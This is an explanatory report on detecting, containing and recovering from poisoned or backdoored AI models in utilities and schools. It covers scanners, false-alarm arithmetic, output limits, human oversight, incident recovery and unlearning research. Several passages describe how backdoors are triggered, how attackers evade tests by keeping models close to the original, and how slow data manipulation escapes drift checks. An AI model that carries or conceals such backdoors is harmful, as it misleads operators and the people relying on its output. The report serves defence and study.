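*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that further trains the suspect model in a restricted way. The method exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven models tested. The researchers had started with 13 models but dropped six whose hidden behaviour was too weak or too similar to an ordinary model's, so this result applies to models with conspicuous hidden behaviour.

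### Assistants that write computer code

Utilities and universities also use language models to write software. A poisoned model could suggest insecure code, such as a script that downloads weather data without checking that it comes from the real weather service. The code would run normally, and an attacker could later send the utility false weather data.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner for models that generate code. The tester names a type of security hole and supplies about 20 unfinished programs in which it could occur. CodeScan adds one token at a time to the end of each program and lets the model continue. This method relies on the tendency of poisoned models to complete the attacker's code once its first token is present, even without the trigger. If many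 of the continuations have the same structure, a second language model checks that structure for the security hole.

Yan and colleagues evaluated CodeScan on 117 models. It flagged all 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters, although in three cases the code it recovered was not the attacker's. It also flagged two of 27 clean models. An older scanner designed for ordinary text flagged 19 of the same 27, because clean models also repeat standard pieces of code. CodeScan took an average of 58 minutes per scan.

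CodeScan worked so well partly because the tester had named the right security hole. It is reasonable to assume a tester can do this for well-known programming errors, which are publicly listed, but there is no such list of the false statements a history tutor might make. When the researchers planted three versions of the same hole in one model, CodeScan found two and missed the third, though the attack rarely worked with that version.

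### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a test flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. These figures are only for illustration, since nobody knows how common poisoned models are. If organisations test 100,000 models:

- 100 are poisoned, and the test flags 90 of them.
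- 99,900 are clean, and the test flags 4,995 of them.

The share of flagged models that are poisoned is

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

More than 98% of the alarms would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share to about 8%. The rate that counts is the one for clean models like the buyer's own, and most studies measure it on very few. The Microsoft scanner's perfect record on 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of the same record:

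0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

Adding a second test of a different type helps more than slightly improving the first. If both tests have the same error rates and their mistakes are unrelated, about 24% of the models that fail both are poisoned. However, two tests that both react to weak refusals will tend to flag the same clean models, so failing the second adds little evidence of poisoning.

Other evidence can change the calculation. If a vendor has just admitted that it no longer trusts one of its contractors, the chance of poisoning before the test might be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The same alarm would then mean a 67% chance that the model is poisoned.

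### What to do with a flag

When a test flags a model, the operator should investigate before concluding that someone tampered with it. The operator should first save the exact version of the model and the inputs that caused the flag, since a supplier may update the model before anyone can repeat the test. The next step is to run the same inputs on the previous version or, if the model is fine-tuned, on the model it was fine-tuned from. If both behave the same way, recent tampering is unlikely, though both could contain an older backdoor.

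The interim response to a failed test should depend on what the model does. A pump controller that fails should go back to fixed settings that day, even though the alarm is probably false, because a few days of less efficient pumping cost little. A college could keep using a flagged essay grader if teachers check its marks.

An organisation that got the model from a supplier should send the supplier the evidence and a specific question, such as why the model recommends a certain lender. An organisation that trained the model itself can search its training records for the suspicious phrase, which may resolve the matter in an hour.

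The investigation may find a real fault that no attacker planted. Such a fault, which Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan, arises when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. A model that predicts pump failures might learn that pumps serviced on Fridays never fail, because one careful technician worked on Fridays. An attacker could exploit this shortcut as easily as a planted backdoor, so the operator should fix the fault whatever its cause.

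Trying to remove a backdoor from a model is risky. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, one of the main components of a language model, the success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But when they removed 90% of a model's components, the backdoors that changed its tone became stronger, and its general ability fell to the level of guessing. Rachapudi and colleagues report cutting attack success to about 1% by training a model on extra data and then making it unlearn that data. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. For a utility or school, replacing the model is usually safer.

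### What a pass is worth

In the example of 100,000 models, 94,905 clean models and 10 poisoned ones pass the test. A pass therefore reduces the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This reduction depends on the 90% detection rate applying to the attack in question. If the attacker uses a method that the test catches only 10% of the time, the chance after a pass is still about 1 in 1,050.

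An attacker can also try to evade the test. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to stay as close as possible to the original on ordinary inputs, so that comparing the two would reveal little difference. In the smaller models, backdoors that changed the tone still worked about 68% of the time. The method mostly failed for backdoors meant to suppress refusals, and it ruined the 8-billion-parameter models, so it is not yet a reliable way to hide a backdoor.

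A pass also only covers the ways the tester used the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor and another that splits the trigger across a conversation. A college would miss the first if it tested the model only before fine-tuning, and the second if it tested only single questions. It should test the assistant again after fine-tuning, with both long and short conversations, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

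A buyer can reasonably conclude from a pass only that this version did not show the listed behaviours on the inputs tried. Those inputs can cover most of the conditions a plant will meet if the product is a small forecasting model with a few input variables, but they cover almost none of what a tutor that accepts any sentence could receive. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated testing team or certification body. Schools would be best served by sharing one, since a single district could hardly afford the searches that need a model's parameters.

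## Running the system, limiting the damage and recovering

A poisoned model can pass every test an operator has the resources for, so operators should run any model in a way that limits the harm it can do. For industry, the fullest advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the Australian Signals Directorate and partners from five other countries. The NSA (2025) announced its release on 3 December 2025. Its starting point is that people remain responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use.

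### Limits outside the model

The principles ask operators to set safe operating bounds for their equipment. Suppose a model f sets a pump's speed from the readings x. A separate controller can receive the model's output and send the pump

command = min( max( f(x), L ), U )

where L and U are the lowest and highest safe speeds. If the model asks for more than U, the pump gets U. This holds for any parameters the model could have, so no training data can change it, and it works even if nobody ever discovers the poisoning. LOOP-LC's generator schedules stayed within physical limits for the same reason. A similar rule can restrict how quickly the speed changes.

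The protection fails if an attacker can reach the controller too, so the computer that runs the model should have no way to change L and U. The controller also needs its own sensors, because a rule that stops the pump at a certain water level is useless if an attacker controls the sensor that measures it. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and against their own senses, which an intruder on the network can't alter.

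The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no standing connection back in. Some plants enforce this with a data diode, a device that carries data in one direction only. An intruder who takes over the AI system then can't use it to reach the pumps. One-way transfer doesn't prevent poisoning, because false readings can still reach the AI system. It also requires a person to carry out whatever the model recommends, which hardly matters for a maintenance forecast but rules out fast automatic control.

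When a model only advises, the agencies suggest having people approve its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for changes. If the model controls equipment directly, a fault can grow before anyone notices, so they want the system to call in a person at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

Operators should also decide in advance when to return to control without AI. A waterworks might go back to fixed settings if the model's estimate of the tank level differs from a separate gauge by 10 centimetres for 15 minutes. A written threshold helps staff on duty, who may be reluctant to overrule an expensive system without one. The agencies warn that staff who depend on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Running one shift a month without AI would preserve that skill and show whether the fallback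 still works.

The agencies firmly advise against using language models for safety decisions because the models tend to produce false information that looks plausible. The risk of poisoning is a further reason to follow this advice. No rule can keep a paragraph of advice within safe bounds the way a controller can keep a pump speed between two numbers. A language model can still draft shift reports, as long as nobody relies on them as a safety check.

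### Harm within the limits

A wide limit on a model's commands can still allow harmful ones. A waterworks may permit chlorine doses from 1 to 4 milligrams per litre because the quality of its raw water varies. On a day when the water needs 3, a poisoned model could order 1 and stay within that range. Measuring the chlorine left after treatment would reveal the error, so a limit on the result protects better than a limit on the command. The load forecast that runs 6% low is harder to stop this way, because the true load could easily be 6% lower than expected.

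Limits don't help against a poisoned detector, because it does harm by raising no alarm, which is also what it does when nothing is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who monitor an automated system can overlook problems it fails to flag. The plant therefore needs some fixed alarms that work without the detector.

The operator can also test the detector after each retraining by replaying a signed collection of recorded faults and simulated attacks. If the new version misses a fault or attack that the old version caught, engineers should inspect the training data added between the two versions. The test covers only faults and attacks that somebody thought to include.

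### How well people catch AI errors

Human approval protects a plant only if people reject bad recommendations. The closest evidence to a control-room setting comes from pilots in a simulator. In one scenario in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), the AI recommended diverting to Hanover, an airport that was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who saw the AI's recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight pilots without AI. The groups were so small that the true increase in risk could be slight or very large.

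Experience gives people some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* found a much smaller effect in radiography, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% for students and 4.3% for qualified staff.

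A backdoor may be well suited to exploiting this trust, because the model can give good answers for months before anyone uses the trigger. Three good answers are probably too few to build such trust. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check what they believed were AI readings of company emissions reports, and whether the first three readings were all correct or all wrong made no real difference.

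People don't always defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In a control room, rejecting correct advice is also dangerous because it could mean ignoring a reliable detector.

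Whether people catch an error depends heavily on its type. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. A planted error in a grader or an operating procedure would probably be closer to this last type, since a careful attacker would avoid obvious mistakes.

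Trained tutors had similar trouble. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 tutors and 48 other people to judge whether examples of praise for students followed a set of guidelines. The AI's labels were right 80% of the time. On the examples the AI got wrong, the tutors erred 52% of the time without its label, 66% when they saw the label, and 75% when the label came with written reasons.

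That last figure is evidence against the joint principles' suggestion that operators ask for explanations of AI output so that people can check it. The agencies themselves say it is an open question whether current explanation methods are adequate for industrial plants. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, written explanations made wrong answers more persuasive and did not significantly improve overall accuracy. A second measurement would probably help an operator more than the model's explanation.

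The review procedure can also discourage people from objecting. In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to type in the right figure after rejecting one rejected fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected fewer correct ones. A school should therefore avoid a system in which a teacher accepts the AI's mark with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it. In the same study, a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

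An organisation can test whether its reviewers notice mistakes in AI advice by running a reliance drill, a method described in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024). A supervisor might add ten wrong recommendations to a month's maintenance list and, before anyone acts on them, withdraw any that staff approve. If staff approve six of the ten, the plant can't rely on human approval as a safeguard.

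### Review and appeals in schools

A school can keep an AI's output from deciding anything important by itself, even though it can't put a mechanical stop on an AI tutor. European law already relies on this idea. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and the human oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act, and raises the question of what conditions the human must meet for the safeguard to be real. A reasonable test is whether the teacher could defend the decision without mentioning the AI's score. Decisions about admissions, failing a student in a course and withdrawing support should all meet this test.

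*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) surveyed 13 teachers in a pilot. Most made minor changes to the AI's marking criteria and none made major ones. The criteria may have been good, or the teachers may not have checked them closely.

It is safer for teachers to mark some essays before they see the AI's marks. This would expose a grader that is generally too generous, but it is a weak test for a backdoor. Suppose 3 of 200 essays contain a trigger and a teacher marks 20 chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one of the three is

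1 − (180 × 179 × 178) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.27

The teacher would do better to compare every student's AI marks with work written under supervision, and reread the essays of students whose results differ most. A tutoring program needs a similar check. If the program estimates that a student has mastered fractions, a five-minute paper test can check the estimate before the student skips a unit.

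Appeals can catch unfairly low marks, but they miss other errors. A student whose trigger phrase earned a top mark has no reason to complain, and a student whom a dropout model missed doesn't know that the college might have offered help. Colleges therefore need both appeals and independent checks.

### Telling drift from attack

The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, on the reasoning that attackers often want a quick and significant effect.

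The guidance's examples of drift include sudden changes. Someone may switch a data feed from miles to kilometres, which multiplies every distance by 1.609. A merger can change who uses which files, and a security model may wrongly flag the new pattern as an intrusion. An abrupt change whose size matches a conversion factor is nearly always a mistake, so an operator who assumes it is an attack could waste days looking for an intruder.

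An attacker can also evade the rule by moving slowly, as in the tank attack. Suppose an intruder lowers each new week of recorded electricity demand by a further 0.2 percentage points, and the operator retrains the model on recent data. After 30 weeks, the records are 6% too low. A check that flags week-to-week jumps of 1% would never detect this. Comparing the records with the total from customers' own meters would show a 2% gap by the tenth week.

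When somebody uses a backdoor's trigger, the model's output changes abruptly, perhaps for an hour, then returns to normal. An episode that short would not show up in monthly performance figures, so the operator needs stored inputs and outputs to reconstruct it.

When a model's performance drops, the operator can run an earlier signed version on the same verified inputs. If the earlier version is still accurate, the fault lies in the newer model, and the operator can look for the cause in the data added between the two versions. If both perform badly, either real conditions have changed or the live inputs are false, and a separate sensor can help decide which. The comparison misleads if the earlier version is already poisoned, or if the plant has changed so much that no older model would work.

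In a college, a new curriculum should affect every class that adopted it. If only one class's records change, someone should read them.

The operator doesn't have to identify the cause before acting. The first step is to stop training on the data, whether the cause is a faulty sensor, a bad export or an intruder.

### Recovery in eight steps

The joint principles ask operators to add AI failures, and attacks on AI systems, to their existing incident plans. A plan for a poisoned model could follow this order:

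1. Isolate the model. Stop its output from reaching equipment or student records, and stop all retraining. Leave the computer switched on if it is safe to do so, because shutting it down can erase evidence.
2. Fall back to fixed settings, manual control or a teacher's judgement.
3. Preserve the evidence. Copy the model, its training data, its recent inputs and outputs, and the access logs. The agencies advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can separate its actions from those of people and other machines.
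4. Trace the data. Start from the wrong outputs, find the records that could have caused them, and look up who supplied or changed those records.
5. Restore a signed earlier version, one that dates from before the first bad record. A version from just before the first symptom may already be poisoned.
6. Retrain on the repaired data.
7. Retest on the cases that went wrong, on ordinary cases, and on data stored separately from the archive.
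8. Notify the supplier, any partners who share the data, and the people whom the wrong outputs affected.

Anyone who may still be acting on the model's output needs a warning on the first day, even though a full account has to wait until the end. Legal deadlines for reporting may also be short.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) presents an automated method for estimating which training records were responsible for a wrong output, and it can start from a single affected case. In the paper's experiments, retraining without those records removed several kinds of poisoning. A small operator can often find such records by hand, by sorting the archive by date, contributor and similarity to the case that went wrong.

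Operators can restore an earlier version of a model only if they kept one, which takes little storage for small models. A load forecaster with 285 parameters, stored at 8 bytes each, takes up about 2 kilobytes, and two years of its hourly training data takes up about 40 megabytes. An operator could keep every version for a decade on one memory stick, preferably locked away and disconnected from the network.

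Customers who must rely on a language model's supplier to trace the tampered data and retrain the model can still isolate it, switch to a fallback system, save the evidence and ask the supplier for an earlier version.

### Whether unlearning removes poisoning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole model. Suppliers of large models would benefit most because their models are so expensive to retrain.

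Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small, old language model. They gave each method every poisoned sample and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poisoning tested.

A general loss of accuracy was the easiest damage to repair. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the remaining images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poisoned ones. This generally failed against targeted attacks, even when overall accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that poisoned samples move a model's parameters a long way, in a direction that training on clean data doesn't reverse.

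Those tests assumed that the defender had found every poisoned sample. In practice some will remain, and then even full retraining can fail. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), the researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining after removing 80% of the manipulated records did not remove the harm. In a dataset of 50,000 records, the defender would have found 400 manipulated records and missed 100. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that existing unlearning methods deteriorate rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80%.

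One method did much better when only some of the bad records were known. It weakens the parameters that matter most to those records, and it removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. However, *Potion* (2024) says the method had limited success and severely damaged the model.

Newer methods work better on some backdoors. A common older technique trains the model to avoid the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that this can backfire because making the attacker's answer less likely makes other answers more likely, so the trigger may start to produce a different wrong answer. An essay grader treated this way might stop giving top marks to essays that contain the trigger phrase and start failing them.

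Their own method trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. In outline, it minimises

error on clean text + difference between the answers with and without the trigger

with extra terms that limit changes inside the model. They tested it in 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, on models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For the attack with rare words as triggers, accuracy on text containing the trigger came within two percentage points of a retrained model's in 12 of 15 cases. Triggers based on sentence structure were harder. In the worst case the repaired model was right 46.8% of the time and the retrained one 78.5%.

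The method needs a good estimate of the trigger, which it gets by searching the training data for poisoned samples. The attacks altered 10% of the examples outside the attacker's chosen class, and an attacker who altered fewer would leave fewer poisoned samples to find. The models were classifiers, so the results may not carry over to an AI tutor that writes open-ended text.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, looked for a way to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They studied eight backdoors in language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training a model to ignore one trigger at a time sometimes disabled other backdoors as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Equally brief training on ordinary text disabled none of the backdoors.

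A supplier might therefore plant a few harmless backdoors and remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. But the two backdoors that made a model print a fixed sentence survived almost intact when the researchers removed other kinds. The same team also made most of the backdoors and used similar three-word triggers, so removal might work differently on a real attacker's.

Unlearning can also create problems. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) presents a backdoor for image classifiers that stays dormant until the operator unlearns certain records. If an organisation uses unlearning to honour privacy requests, an attacker could activate the backdoor by asking it to delete those records. Later training can also undo unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning one model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the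 hazardous knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. That experiment did not concern poisoning, but it is another reason to repeat the tests after any fine-tuning.

Utilities and colleges should simply retrain their small predictive models. For a large language model, unlearning may be a useful stopgap while the supplier prepares a clean version, and the customer should test the result as if it were a new model.

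### A poisoned load forecaster

Consider again the grid operator whose forecasts run 6% low because an intruder cut the recorded load by 20% in a random 30% of hours. Suppose the operator has a rule to fall back if the average error over a week, counting low forecasts as negative, passes 3% in either direction. If a clean model's daily average error has a standard deviation of 3% and the days are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly average is

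3% / √7 ≈ 1.1%

The poisoned model would break the rule in its first full week more than 99% of the time. A clean model would break it in about one week out of 120, though false alarms would be somewhat more common in practice because real errors persist through a heatwave or a holiday.

The operator isolates the new model and runs the previous signed version on the same weather data. The old version forecasts well, so demand hasn't suddenly grown, and the operator can use that version as the fallback. The operator holds some extra reserve until the old version has forecast accurately for a few days.

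Engineers copy the logs and compare the hourly load archive with records from the power stations and the connections to neighbouring grids. They find about 5,256 hourly load values that are 20% too low, all changed by one account. They also look for other data that account changed, because an intruder who could edit the load archive may have edited other archives.

The engineers can safely drop the altered hours, because the attacker chose them at random and 12,264 good ones remain. If the attacker had altered only cold winter evenings, deleting them would remove the examples the model most needs, and the engineers would have to rebuild those hours from meter readings. Retraining takes little time. The retest must use load data from outside the archive. The operator then informs neighbouring grid operators that rely on its forecasts. The whole recovery might take a week.

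### A poisoned dropout model

A college would find its problem much later. Take the early-warning model whose training data listed 50 of 200 past dropouts as graduates. It predicts that 150 of this year's 1,000 students will leave, and 200 do. Chance would typically move the total by only about 11 students:

√(1,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 11

The college learns this at the end of the year, when the damage is done. A rise in fees could have caused the same gap, so staff compare the list of past graduates with the register of degrees awarded. They find that fifty people on the list have no degree.

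The college stops using the model and uses a simple rule instead, such as contacting anyone who has missed two weeks of classes. Staff save the access logs, but if the student records system deletes them after 90 days, the college may never learn who made the changes. Colleges should keep these logs for at least as long as it takes to find out whether a prediction was right.

Staff should correct the 50 records rather than delete them. Deletion would leave 150 dropouts among 950 students, or 15.8%, when the true rate was 20%, so the retrained model would still underestimate the risk. If staff found and corrected only 40 of the 50, the archive would show 190 dropouts among 1,000 students, or 19%. Unlearning aims for the same result as deletion, so it would not have solved this problem even if it had worked perfectly.

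After retraining, the college tests the model on a recent year with verified outcomes, separately for each degree programme. It also has to find the students it failed. Because the poisoned model understated every risk by about a quarter, the college's 35% threshold for offering help missed students whose true risk was between 35% and about 47%:

0.35 / 0.75 ≈ 0.47

Advisers can rescore last year's students with the repaired model and call those in that range who are still enrolled. For some who are no longer enrolled, an invitation to return may be the only remedy.

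### What a small operator can afford

Many of the most useful steps need staff time and little new equipment.

| Step | Small waterworks | Small school or college |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard outside the model | Float switches and fixed alarms, often already in place | A teacher decides every mark that counts |
| An independent check | Weekly readings with a handheld meter | One supervised piece of work each term |
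| Practice without the AI | One shift a month | One week a term |
| Saved versions | The model and archive on an offline drive, with hashes | Monthly copies of marks and enrolment records |
| A reliance drill | Ten false maintenance recommendations a year | Ten false marks a year |
| Help from others | Investigation after an attack, and data diodes | Everything that involves the inside of a language model |

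A waterworks that can't afford a data diode can have its own computer send a file to the AI service each night and block all incoming connections. This block is weaker than a diode because software enforces it, but it removes the permanent route into the plant.

Waterworks and schools are unlikely to have staff who can trace influence through a model or attempt unlearning, but with small models they can manage without either. Most also can't monitor their systems around the clock. A waterworks should spend first on protections that work unattended, such as a float switch. A school can usually wait a day for a person to check a score, provided that its software doesn't act on the score before then.
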